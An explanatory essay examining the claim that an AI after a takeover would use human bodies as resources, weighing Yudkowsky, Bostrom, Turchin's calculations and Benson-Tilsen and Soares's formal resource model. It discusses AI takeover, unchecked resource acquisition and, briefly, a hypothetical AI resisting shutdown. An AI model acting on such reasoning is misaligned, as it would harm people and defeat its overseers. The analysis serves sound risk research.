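# Are human bodies a significant resource for an AI that seeks matter?

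## The warning that people are made of usable atoms

Some researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. It would need matter and energy to pursue a goal unrelated to people, and it would take both wherever it found them, including in human bodies. Most people first encounter this idea in a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

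Critics reply that human bodies are a tiny fraction of the matter and energy within such a system's reach, so it would have little reason to use them. Defenders answer that even a small gain would be a reason, or that people would die anyway from losing their land and sunlight. Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions, which are easier to distinguish after looking at the original argument.

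Yudkowsky's sentence appeared near the end of a passage about speed in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, works out how proteins fold, and perhaps a week later has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things from individual atoms and molecules. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill us unless it chose the new arrangement with people in mind. In this context, the sentence is about an AI that takes the whole solar system, of which human bodies are a very small part.

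Later versions of the warning put less emphasis on the atoms in people's bodies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) left out the atoms and wrote about the scarce resources people need to survive. They argued that an AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that people would probably not last if it had better uses for that energy than supporting them. In a later exchange that the economist Caplan (2016) posted online, Yudkowsky wrote in terms of opportunity cost, the value of whatever you give up by not putting a thing to another use. He used the paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI whose goal leaves people out. It wants as many paperclips as possible, and leaving you alive means giving up the ones it could have made from you.

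The other much-quoted statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would still, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. He added in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He repeated the line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow says the line echoes Yudkowsky.

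The "certainly" applies only to a weak claim, since anything with mass is a physical resource in some sense. Bostrom hedged on whether an AI would go to the trouble of using people. In an interview, Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he first said that a paperclip maximiser would remove people because they could switch it off, and only then that it "might also want to use the atoms in our bodies".

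### From goals to atoms

In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI can achieve almost any goal more fully if it has more matter, energy, space and time.
2. Its goals need not include human welfare.
3. People, and the things they live on, consist of matter and energy.
4. So an AI that gives people no weight, and is able to take that matter and energy, will take it.

The claim about resources goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. The version in the conference proceedings (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy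 itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, to serve its goal of playing chess. Omohundro reasoned that computing and acting both require space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and that "[a]lmost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources".

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, starts from that last line and tests it on goals that look modest. One example is an AI that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. A brick would probably hold the button down, but the AI could also build a fortress around it and store energy for repairs, and using up one more star might raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. The article gives a sufficient condition for an AI to have a use for every joule it can get. Let U be how well an outcome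 satisfies the AI's goal, and E[U | π] the average of U over the possible outcomes of a plan π, weighted by their probabilities. The condition is that for every plan πᵢ there is another plan πⱼ that uses one more joule and has E[U | πⱼ] > E[U | πᵢ], however small the difference.

Bostrom named the general pattern instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as gaining resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom considers and rejects the objection that an AI with no rivals and nobody to impress would settle for a modest amount. Once an AI can build a self-replicating spacecraft, it needs only one successful launch for the copies to collect the rest of the reachable universe, so expansion can be worthwhile even for rather marginal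 benefits. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter for defences, or for computers to plan the planet's affairs better. Even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, provided the checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

Gallow makes the good objection that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. He might find it useful to be a billionaire, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if an AI wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or repurposing your atoms would just delay the milk. Gallow then models an AI's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might be, draws the function at random, and asks which choices it would make rational.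 He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires, and open up more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources.

How much this weakens the warning depends on which goals one samples from. Gallow samples from every possible assignment of numbers to worlds, and the great majority of those match no goal that anybody could write down. Arbital's article starts from goals that a short computer program could express (between 20 and 1,000 bits) and counts a means as convergent if, intuitively, at least 90 per cent of those goals favour it. That set of goals is more relevant, but whether a means meets the threshold is judged rather than proved. Neither procedure looks much like the way engineers train AIs, and Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may well end up wanting to do that task.

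The remaining claim covers fewer goals than "almost any goal". An AI in a hurry to get a quart of milk has no use for people's atoms, and Arbital's article makes a similar exception for an AI with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for side effects. An AI whose goal is to make ever more paperclips, or compute ever more digits of pi, does have a use for them. The dispute about bodies concerns AIs with open-ended goals like these.

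Such goals can leave people out because of what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the formulation too full of jargon to judge.

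The argument about atoms concerns only one kind of AI, an indifferent one, whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. This excludes an AI that even slightly prefers a world with people in it, as well as one that dislikes them. Soares defends the warning for this case in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all life that began on Earth, and acknowledges that a separate argument is needed to show that real AIs would be indifferent.

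Indifference to people does not always lead an AI to harm them. Bostrom allows that an AI interested only in calculating digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. It would destroy people once it expected that to produce more.

The argument also applies to the goods, buildings, livestock, land and energy supply that people own, occupy or use. Together with human bodies, these can be called controlled matter. An AI that wants resources has no reason to take only the bodies, or to take them first.

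None of these steps shows that an AI could acquire anything, but all the main positions on the value of bodies assume, for the sake of argument, that it could. The paperclip maximiser in the Oxford University Press interview is "powerful enough to get its way", and the one in Arbital's article begins unopposed. The event that would put AIs in that position is usually called a takeover, in which they seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can still have a view about what would happen to people after one.

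### Four questions in one sentence

Given a takeover, somebody who accepts or rejects Yudkowsky's sentence could be answering any of four questions.

The literal question is how much energy and which useful elements a machine could extract from a human body, and what the extraction would require. Chemistry and engineering can answer much of it.

People also control farmland, cities and power stations, which together are a far larger resource than their bodies. An AI might badly want the land but have no use for the people on it.

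Taking those things could kill people, though they might in principle survive in a small reserve while the AI used everything else. Soares gives the example of an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical set of collectors that captures most of its light. The Earth would then freeze, killing people even though the AI had not taken their atoms. People could also die much earlier from climate damage caused by an industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run mining, manufacturing and energy use after a takeover.

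An indifferent AI's goals give it no reason to spare people, though it may have practical reasons to do so. A real AI might not be indifferent. It might have a slight motive to spare people, one for which it would give up only a minute fraction of its resources, but that may be enough.

Whether an AI would want human bodies as material is a separate question from whether people would survive its use of other resources. Even if bodies are worthless as material, people could starve if an AI took their farmland, or freeze if it built a Dyson swarm that blocked their sunlight. Evidence that people would die in these ways doesn't support the claim that an AI would want their carbon.

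### A coin on the pavement

People in this dispute also often switch between two measures of how much a resource matters. One is its share, which is its size as a fraction of all the resources an AI could reach. The other is its net gain, which is what it adds to the AI's goals minus what the AI gives up to collect it, regardless of its share.

Suppose a woman with $100,000 in the bank sees a 25-cent coin on the pavement. The coin is one part in 400,000 of her savings. If bending down takes five cents' worth of effort, she gains 20 cents by picking it up, and she would gain the same amount if she had ten times the savings. If the coin were under a grating that took ten dollars' worth of time and tools to lift, she would lose $9.75 by retrieving it, even though it would still be the same share of her wealth.

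Soares argues that an indifferent AI need not choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things. It can harvest both, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have also given a formal proof for a simplified model. The argument is right as far as it goes, but the AI would also have to count whatever else its collecting machines could have done with the time. If the gain from collecting bodies is very small, that other work could be worth more. Arbital's article illustrates the general point with air fares. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco may be better than not going, but it is still a bad buy when someone else is selling one for $400.

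Human bodies are a tiny share of the world's resources. This is weak evidence that an indifferent AI would leave them alone, but much stronger evidence that an AI with a slight motive to spare them would. If the woman had seen a child drop the coin, very little kindness would have been enough to make her hand it back, because keeping it would do so little for her. The same trace of kindness might not have been enough if the child had dropped an envelope with $50,000 in it.

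## The view that bodies are a negligible resource

Critics of the warning rely mostly on arithmetic. They grant that an AI has taken over and wants as much matter and energy as it can get, then add up what is available. They conclude that human bodies are such a small share of the total that the AI could use nearly everything else before going without them made any practical difference.

Even without counting Jupiter's matter, an AI that takes over Earth would have far better resources than human bodies, such as farms, cities and power stations.

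### Bodies against everything else people control

All human bodies together weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gets 398 million tonnes by multiplying the 2021 population, 7.95 billion, by an average weight of 50 kilograms, including children. The population has grown by a few per cent since then, but the quantities compared here differ by much more than that.

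Human-made objects weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The estimate comes from Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, who counted the solid, lifeless things that people have made and not yet demolished or taken out of service. Dividing one by the other gives

1.1 × 10¹² tonnes ÷ 3.98 × 10⁸ tonnes ≈ 2,760.

For every kilogram of human body, there are more than two and a half tonnes of buildings, roads, machines and other objects. This comparison overstates bodies' share, because Elhacham and colleagues left water out of their estimate for objects, and more than half of an adult's weight is water. Without the water in bodies, the figure rises to nearly six tonnes per kilogram. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes of new objects a year, so the stock grew by the weight of all human bodies every five days.

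Most of that mass is concrete and gravel, which an AI might want less than flesh. Plastic is a fairer comparison because it is mostly carbon and burns much better than a body. The same researchers estimate that all the plastic in use or thrown away weighs 8 billion tonnes, 20 times as much as all human bodies.

Farm animals are the closest substitute for people because they consist of the same materials in much the same proportions. The Weizmann Institute estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, roughly 1.6 times as much as people. Cattle alone outweigh people, at 420 million tonnes according to Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals*. Farmers also keep livestock in fields and sheds built for handling them. An AI that wanted large amounts of animal tissue would do better to start with livestock than with people. Crops add another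 10 billion tonnes of dry matter.

Livestock production takes up 26 per cent of the Earth's land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* (2020), and a third of all arable land grows animal feed. That 26 per cent comes to more than 30 million square kilometres, whereas everyone alive could stand on about 4,000, with half a square metre each. If the AI wanted soil as material, the top metre of the livestock land would provide around 40 trillion tonnes, or 100,000 times the mass of all human bodies.

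### What a body contains

Weight is a crude measure of a resource's value, since a small amount of a rare material such as platinum can be worth more than a large amount of a common one. The view that bodies are negligible therefore also depends on whether they contain anything an AI would struggle to find elsewhere.

About three quarters of a body's mass is oxygen and hydrogen, mostly in water. All human bodies together contain about 0.2 cubic kilometres of water, an amount the Amazon discharges into the Atlantic in less than 20 minutes. Nitrogen is even easier to find elsewhere. A 50-kilogram person contains about 1.3 kilograms of it, while the air above one square metre of ground contains nearly eight tonnes, enough for 6,000 people.

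Industry already moves the body's more interesting elements in bulk. Iron, for example, makes up about 60 parts per million of a human body, so all bodies together contain about 24,000 tonnes of it. *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025* (Jardim, 2026) reports from industry figures that mills produced 1.85 billion tonnes of steel in 2025, or about 3,500 tonnes a minute. At that rate, they produce 24,000 tonnes in about seven minutes.

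The US Geological Survey's annual summary *Phosphate Rock* (2026) puts world production capacity at 63.7 million tonnes of phosphorus pentoxide, which contains 27.8 million tonnes of phosphorus. Its annual summary *Potash* (2026) estimates that farmers used 41.6 million tonnes of potassium oxide as fertiliser, which contains 34.5 million tonnes of potassium. For carbon, the natural comparison is the roughly 10 billion tonnes that people release each year by burning fossil fuels.

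| Element | Fraction of body mass | Amount in all bodies | Yearly flow | Time for the flow to equal all bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.006% | 24,000 tonnes | 1.85 billion tonnes of steel | 7 minutes |
| Carbon | 18% | 72 million tonnes | about 10 billion tonnes from fossil fuels | 2 to 3 days |
| Potassium | 0.2% | 0.8 million tonnes | 34.5 million tonnes in fertiliser | 8 days |
| Phosphorus | 0.6–1.1% | 2.4–4.4 million tonnes | 27.8 million tonnes of production capacity | 1 to 2 months |

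Steelmaking gives a rough check on the carbon result, which depends on a round figure for fossil fuels. worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) reports that making a tonne of steel releases 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 2025 output, that is 3.55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, containing just under a billion tonnes of carbon. The steel industry therefore emits as much carbon in about four weeks as all human bodies contain.

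Bodies compare best with mines as a source of phosphorus. Reference tables disagree about how much phosphorus a body contains, so the table here gives a range, and mines running below capacity would take longer to produce the same amount than it suggests. Even so, a month or two of mine production would be a small gain. Most of the present demand for phosphorus and potassium also comes from fertiliser, so an AI that had stopped growing food for people would have most of the mines' output available for other uses.

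Bodies are particularly poor in the materials people use to build machines. An average 50-kilogram lump of the Earth's crust contains about 14 kilograms of silicon, 4 kilograms of aluminium and 2.5 kilograms of iron. A 50-kilogram person contains about a gram of silicon, 0.04 grams of aluminium and 3 grams of iron. A small paperclip weighs about a gram, so the paperclip maximiser in Yudkowsky's exchange with Caplan would get enough iron from one person to make three steel paperclips. It could perhaps make clips from carbon, or turn one element into another if its technology were good enough, but it could do the same with coal or gravel.

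These elements are plentiful, but some are harder to collect than others. Carbon is much less concentrated in the air than in a human body, though the air contains more than 10,000 times as much of it as all human bodies combined. Concentration might matter to an AI that was still building its first factories on Earth, but it wouldn't be a reason to prefer people to cattle, wood or plastic, which are also concentrated sources of carbon and are each more abundant.

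### What a body would yield as fuel

The best-known estimate of the energy in a human body comes, slightly awkwardly, from research on cannibalism. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, wanted to know whether prehistoric people ate one another for the calories. He combined chemical analyses of four men's bodies and arrived at 143,771 kilocalories for a man of about 66 kilograms. That works out at 9.1 million joules per kilogram, and for everybody at

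9.1 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram × 3.98 × 10¹¹ kilograms ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules.

The figure is rough because it comes from only four men, and women and children have different proportions of fat and muscle. Cole also counted the energy a person could get by digesting the protein and fat. Burning protein releases more energy than digesting it, but boiling off the body's water in a furnace would use roughly a seventh of the total. These two corrections have opposite effects, and neither is large enough to change the conclusion.

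The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, so the energy in all human bodies would meet demand for a little over two days. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules of sunlight every second, so in 21 seconds it receives as much energy as the bodies contain. A more generous estimate of 5 × 10¹⁸ joules for the bodies raises these figures to three days and half a minute.

Even this comparison overstates the value of bodies as an energy source, because an AI could burn them only once. The power stations, oilfields and solar panels that people control would supply the same amount of energy every two days. Over ten years, without anything new being built, they would supply well over a thousand times as much as the bodies. Other living things also hold thousands of times more chemical energy than human bodies, which may matter more to an AI confined to Earth.

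Cole also compared people with the other animals that prehistoric hunters ate. A person has about the food value expected of an animal that size, and much less than a horse, a bison or a mammoth. People were presumably also harder to hunt than small game, since they can fight, run and think their way out of trouble. Cole took the poor return as a sign that many of the cannibals had social or cultural reasons for eating people. An AI that had already taken over might catch people easily, but their bodies would still yield little energy. If it did round people up, a need for fuel would be an unlikely explanation.

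By the same figures, people's consumption is a larger resource than their bodies. Cole assumes that a modern man eats 2,400 kilocalories a day, which equals the energy content of his body every 60 days. An AI that took over the food supply and used it as fuel would gain more energy in three months than it could get by burning the people who had been eating it. Food is only a small part of the energy people use.

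A more advanced AI might have much better ways to get energy from matter than burning it. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the mass of one 50-kilogram person is equivalent to 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is more than the chemical energy in all human bodies combined. If an AI could convert even a small part of that into useful energy, a body would be an extremely rich fuel. But the formula depends only on mass, so 50 kilograms of gravel would be just as rich. The material matters more for nuclear fusion, which joins atomic nuclei together and works best with light elements such as hydrogen, but the oceans contain vastly more hydrogen than people do. Better technology would therefore raise the value of bodies and of the alternatives, and bodies would remain a tiny share of the total.

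### Turchin's calculation

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, has worked out this share for the whole solar system. He makes four assumptions:

1. The AI can't yet collect matter from beyond the solar system. Turchin thinks human atoms would lose most of their value to it once it reached other stars.
2. It has nanotechnology that can take whole planets apart.
3. It wants atoms, and nothing else: neither energy nor information.
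4. The value of matter to the AI rises in a straight line, so that twice the mass is worth twice as much.

Under these assumptions, the value of human bodies is simply their fraction of the available mass. Turchin takes 7.5 billion people at 70 kilograms each, which gives 5.25 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms for the planets, most of it in Jupiter. The fraction is

5.25 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2.6 × 10²⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶,

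or one part in five thousand trillion. His one-line summary instead gives 0.00000000000000002, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. That seems to be a slip with the zeros, since it is ten times smaller than the result of his own calculation. He also gives everyone an adult's weight. With the 50-kilogram average and the larger 2021 population, the fraction falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The third assumption is a larger problem, because it treats every atom as equally useful. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, and an AI that wanted metals and rock might have little use for either. If it counted only Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, which together weigh about 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, Turchin's figure for bodies would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. That is some 200 times his original answer but still less than one part in 20 trillion, so the share can remain tiny even after quite serious changes to the inputs.

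The fourth assumption probably overstates the value of bodies, if anything. Many goals have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra tonne of matter adds less than the one before. An AI with such a goal that already had the rest of the solar system's matter would gain less from bodies than their share of the total mass implies. The calculation would understate their value only in odd cases, such as a goal that needed exactly that last bit of mass to succeed.

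Turchin himself raises the obvious objection that people can't live in a vacuum. An AI that took the Earth apart would kill everyone, even if it left their bodies alone. He therefore works out what it would take to dismantle the planet and keep people alive.

Turchin's first option is to upload people, which means copying their minds into computers. He thinks the computers could easily weigh a thousand times less than the bodies. His second option avoids the dispute over whether an upload would be the same person, or a person at all. The AI would build a space station where people can live much as they do now. He allows 1,000 kilograms of station for every kilogram of person, for a total of 5.25 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. The station would use 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the planets' mass.

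This allowance of 70 tonnes per person looks low, since the objects that Elhacham and colleagues counted come to about 140 tonnes per person. A station would also need its own air, soil and protection from radiation, which the Earth already supplies. But the conclusion would hold even if the allowance were much too low. A station 100 times heavier, at 7,000 tonnes per person, would still take only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the mass.

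Turchin then turns the mass into time. He supposes that the AI needs a billion seconds, a little over 30 years, to turn all the planets into spaceships. If it sets aside 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the material for people, the delay is

2 × 10⁻¹³ × 10⁹ seconds = 0.0002 seconds,

or 0.2 milliseconds. The heavier station would cost 20 milliseconds. On the same rule, leaving the bodies alone, without the station, would cost 0.2 millionths of a second.

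He points out that even 0.2 milliseconds might be worth something to an AI expanding through the universe at close to the speed of light. By his account the AI's reach would be 150 kilometres shorter after such a delay, but light covers only about 60 kilometres in that time. He also suggests that a thin shell of space around an enormous sphere could contain more than 1,000 stars. He assumes that the universe holds 10²⁴ stars and measures 10²¹ light-milliseconds across its radius. With those inputs the shell contains about 600:

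3 × 10²⁴ × 0.2 ÷ 10²¹ = 600.

(The 3 is there because volume grows with the cube of the radius.) These mistakes don't affect the main result, because the loss is less than one part in a hundred trillion of what the AI would have, whether it is 600 stars or 1,000.

The delay is less certain than the share because it depends on the AI holding back its ships until it has finished with every planet. An AI could instead launch them as they became ready, and in Bostrom's account of self-replicating spacecraft, a single successful launch is enough to begin the expansion. If the AI left the material for the station until last, sparing people might not delay the first launch.

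In a discussion of the calculation, Turchin also considered a much more generous policy, in which the AI leaves the whole Earth alone and builds its ships from other planets and asteroids. He guessed that this would delay the AI by about a year, give or take a factor of ten, and that it would lose about a billionth of everything it could get. A one-year delay is roughly 160 billion times the delay from building the station.

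The Earth's mass explains little of the extra time. The Earth accounts for about 0.23 per cent of the mass of the planets, so by Turchin's rule its absence should delay the AI by only 27 days. A longer delay makes sense if the Earth is useful for other reasons. Turchin mentions its ores, which water and living things have concentrated over a very long time, and an AI that began here could also use existing factories and power stations. But the Earth's gravity makes it hard to lift anything into space, and work in the asteroid belt would be simpler. Turchin guessed the figure of a year rather than calculating it, but it suggests that an AI deciding whether to spare people would have to consider time and location much more than atoms.

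### Taking the property and leaving the bodies

The inventory supports the view that bodies are a negligible resource, without relying on Turchin or on spaceships. Objects, crops, livestock and human bodies add up to about 1,111 billion tonnes, and the bodies are 0.4 billion of that. An AI could therefore take 99.96 per cent of this part of controlled matter, and the whole energy supply, without using a single body as material. If it also took the top metre of soil under the livestock land, the figure for matter would be 99.999 per cent.

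So predicting that an AI would strip human civilisation for resources doesn't imply predicting that it would use people's bodies. A paperclip maximiser that seized the world's steel mills and the electricity to run them could make far more paperclips in ordinary factories than people ever have, without using anyone's atoms. The two predictions are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky's sentence mentions only the atoms in your body, while most of the resources are around you.

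These sums include only the elements or fuel in a person's body and leave out what the person knows. An AI might want that knowledge, or want to study how brains work. But it could get most of what it wanted by asking people or observing them, and grinding up a brain for its carbon would destroy the information.

Even if human bodies are a negligible resource, an AI that takes people's property could still kill them by depriving them of food, homes and power.

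The arithmetic also doesn't show that an AI would get nothing from bodies. By Cole's figures, a 50-kilogram person could yield about 127 kilowatt-hours of heat. A power station that turned 40 per cent of it into electricity would produce about 50 kilowatt-hours, worth $2.50 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The AI would have to find the body, carry it to the power station and dry it, using machines that could have been doing other work. If all of that, including the lost work, cost less than $2.50, the AI would make a net gain on each body, even if it could later use all of Jupiter.

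## The view that an indifferent AI would take even small gains

Critics of the warning argue that people are safe because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't follow, however large the solar system is. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reposted from Twitter, he points out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, but you can't conclude from this that he will give you $77.18.

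Yudkowsky chose that sum to match the Earth's sunlight. The Earth catches about 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI with a Dyson swarm would lose that fraction of its energy income by leaving a gap for the planet. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is

4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170 billion ≈ $77.18.

Arnault can easily afford to spend $77 on something, but whether he does depends on what he wants. He is also unlikely to benefit you by accident. If he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

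Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need much solar energy to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

He and Soares give the same answer in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that you could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it in surplus. On this view, an AI would set aside 800 gigawatts for people only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power.

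To spare the Earth, the AI would have to do some work as well as give up some sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so keeping a gap in line with the planet would be hard. The AI would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth, or the heat would kill us. On the other hand, the AI wouldn't need to build collectors to fill the gap, and Yudkowsky's $77 doesn't account for that saving.

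All of this concerns sunlight, and human bodies are a much smaller resource. At Turchin's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the planets' mass, they would correspond to about three thousandths of a cent of Arnault's fortune. As with the coin on the pavement, the decision depends on how the gain compares with the effort of collecting it, which neither dollar figure measures.

### A model with regions and resources

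*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the comparison. This was partly a response to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

The model world consists of n regions, and region i is in state sᵢ. At each step the AI chooses an action for every region, and the action can change that region's state. The AI also divides a stock of resources among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or metal, but also a manufacturing technique or the means to reach a distant region.

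The AI scores the final state of the world by adding up a score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

It then follows whichever strategy gives the highest total. The theorems use four definitions:

- The AI is indifferent to region i if the region's state never affects its score, so that Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for every pair of states s and s′.
- An action is null if it produces no new resources, and non-null if it does.
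- A cheap lunch in region i is a series of actions there that produces something new and returns, at every step, whatever it borrowed. If it borrows nothing, it is a free lunch.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with the AI's strategy if it borrows only what the strategy doesn't need in other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later produce at least that much. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires borrowed resources to be returned within each step. A panel qualifies only if the whole period from making it to recovering the energy counts as one step.

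Theorem 1 is the weakest result. Suppose that region i offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the AI's best strategies, and that the AI is indifferent to region i. Then at least one best strategy includes a non-null action there. If the compatible strategy produces nothing in region i, the AI can add the cheap lunch and get back all the resources it used, so its plans for the other regions go ahead as before. Because the AI is indifferent to region i, the total value stays the same. The theorem therefore shows that taking the resources is as good as leaving them, but doesn't give the AI a reason to take them.

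Theorem 2 supplies the reason. Let u be the highest score the AI can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for the other regions that uses resources from region i, and suppose that a compatible cheap lunch delivers them in time. If the AI is indifferent to region i and

U(b) > u,

then every best strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The proof takes two lines. Region i adds the same constant, uᵢ, whatever the AI does there. With the resources the AI can get U(b) + uᵢ, and without them it can get at most u + uᵢ, which is less.

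Theorem 3 allows the AI to care about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the most that the region's state could matter to it:

Δuᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|.

If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ,

then every best strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. Even if taking the resources turned the region from the best possible state into the worst, the AI would gain more elsewhere than it lost there.

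This leads to the rule on which the whole debate turns. The difference U(b) − u is a net gain. Split it into g, what the region's resources let the AI achieve elsewhere, and c, what the AI gives up to collect them. Then replace Δuᵢ, which is a worst case, with k, the amount by which the AI prefers the region left alone to the region after collection. The AI takes the resource if

g > c + k.

The rule is slightly more general than the theorems, because a cheap lunch by definition involves no permanent loss, so c is zero. But the AI in the model always picks the strategy with the highest total, and would still do so if some strategies involved a loss.

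If an AI doesn't care about the region at all, k is zero and the rule becomes g > c, which doesn't depend on a resource's share of the total. Critics who call bodies negligible have shown that g is tiny compared with everything else the AI could have, but to show that an indifferent AI would leave bodies alone, they would have to show that g is smaller than c.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X (spent). The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

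Suppose there are three regions of four bits each. People live in one of them, and the AI is indifferent to that region. The other two contain four 0s and four 1s in total, and the AI values each of those 1s equally.

If the AI leaves the human region alone, it has to burn its own bits for energy. It burns two of its four 0s and uses the energy to flip the other two, so it ends with 4 + 2 = 6 ones. (Burning a 1 to flip a 0 gains nothing.) If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all four of its 0s and end with 8 ones. Each human bit is therefore worth half a 1 to the AI. Which human bits were 0s and which were 1s might have mattered a great deal to the people, but it doesn't change the AI's total.

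Collection is free in this world. Suppose instead that each human bit costs the AI c to collect, measured in 1s. Its final score is then:

| Human bits burned | Score if collection is free | Score if c = 0.3 | Score if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Each bit is worth 0.5 to the AI, and collecting it subtracts an amount c from that value. When c is 0.3, the AI still does best by burning all four bits. When c is above 0.5, for example 0.6, it does best by leaving the region alone. If the AI also valued each intact human bit at k, it would spare the region whenever c + k was more than 0.5. With c at 0.45, a k only slightly above 0.05 would be enough.

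If collection is free again and the AI's own regions hold a million 0s, the AI can make 500,000 1s without the human bits and 500,002 with them. The human region is now a tiny share of the universe, but burning it still adds two 1s. Yudkowsky made this point with his Arnault example.

An AI with diminishing returns would make the same choice, provided it could foresee the results. The two extra 1s would matter less to it, but so would any 1s it used up in the collection. Diminishing returns would help people only if the AI had a reason to forgo the gain other than the number of 1s, such as a little concern for people.

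Abundant resources can still protect the human region if they serve only as fuel. Suppose the earlier AI with four 0s and four 1s discovers a barren region of a thousand bits that it doesn't care about. Four of those bits supply all the energy it can use. It can reach eight 1s without touching the human region, so the human bits add nothing.

The reply to the critics therefore assumes that the AI's wants grow with its territory. A paperclip maximiser meets this condition, because it can use new territory as material and as somewhere to put paperclips. It also wants paperclips in the human region, so it isn't indifferent to that region in the model's sense, even though it gives no weight to people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deal with this case by having the AI value 1s in the human region as well. The AI then burns every bit there or sets it to 1, with at most one exception, and people lose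 whatever other pattern they preferred.

### How much would the AI take?

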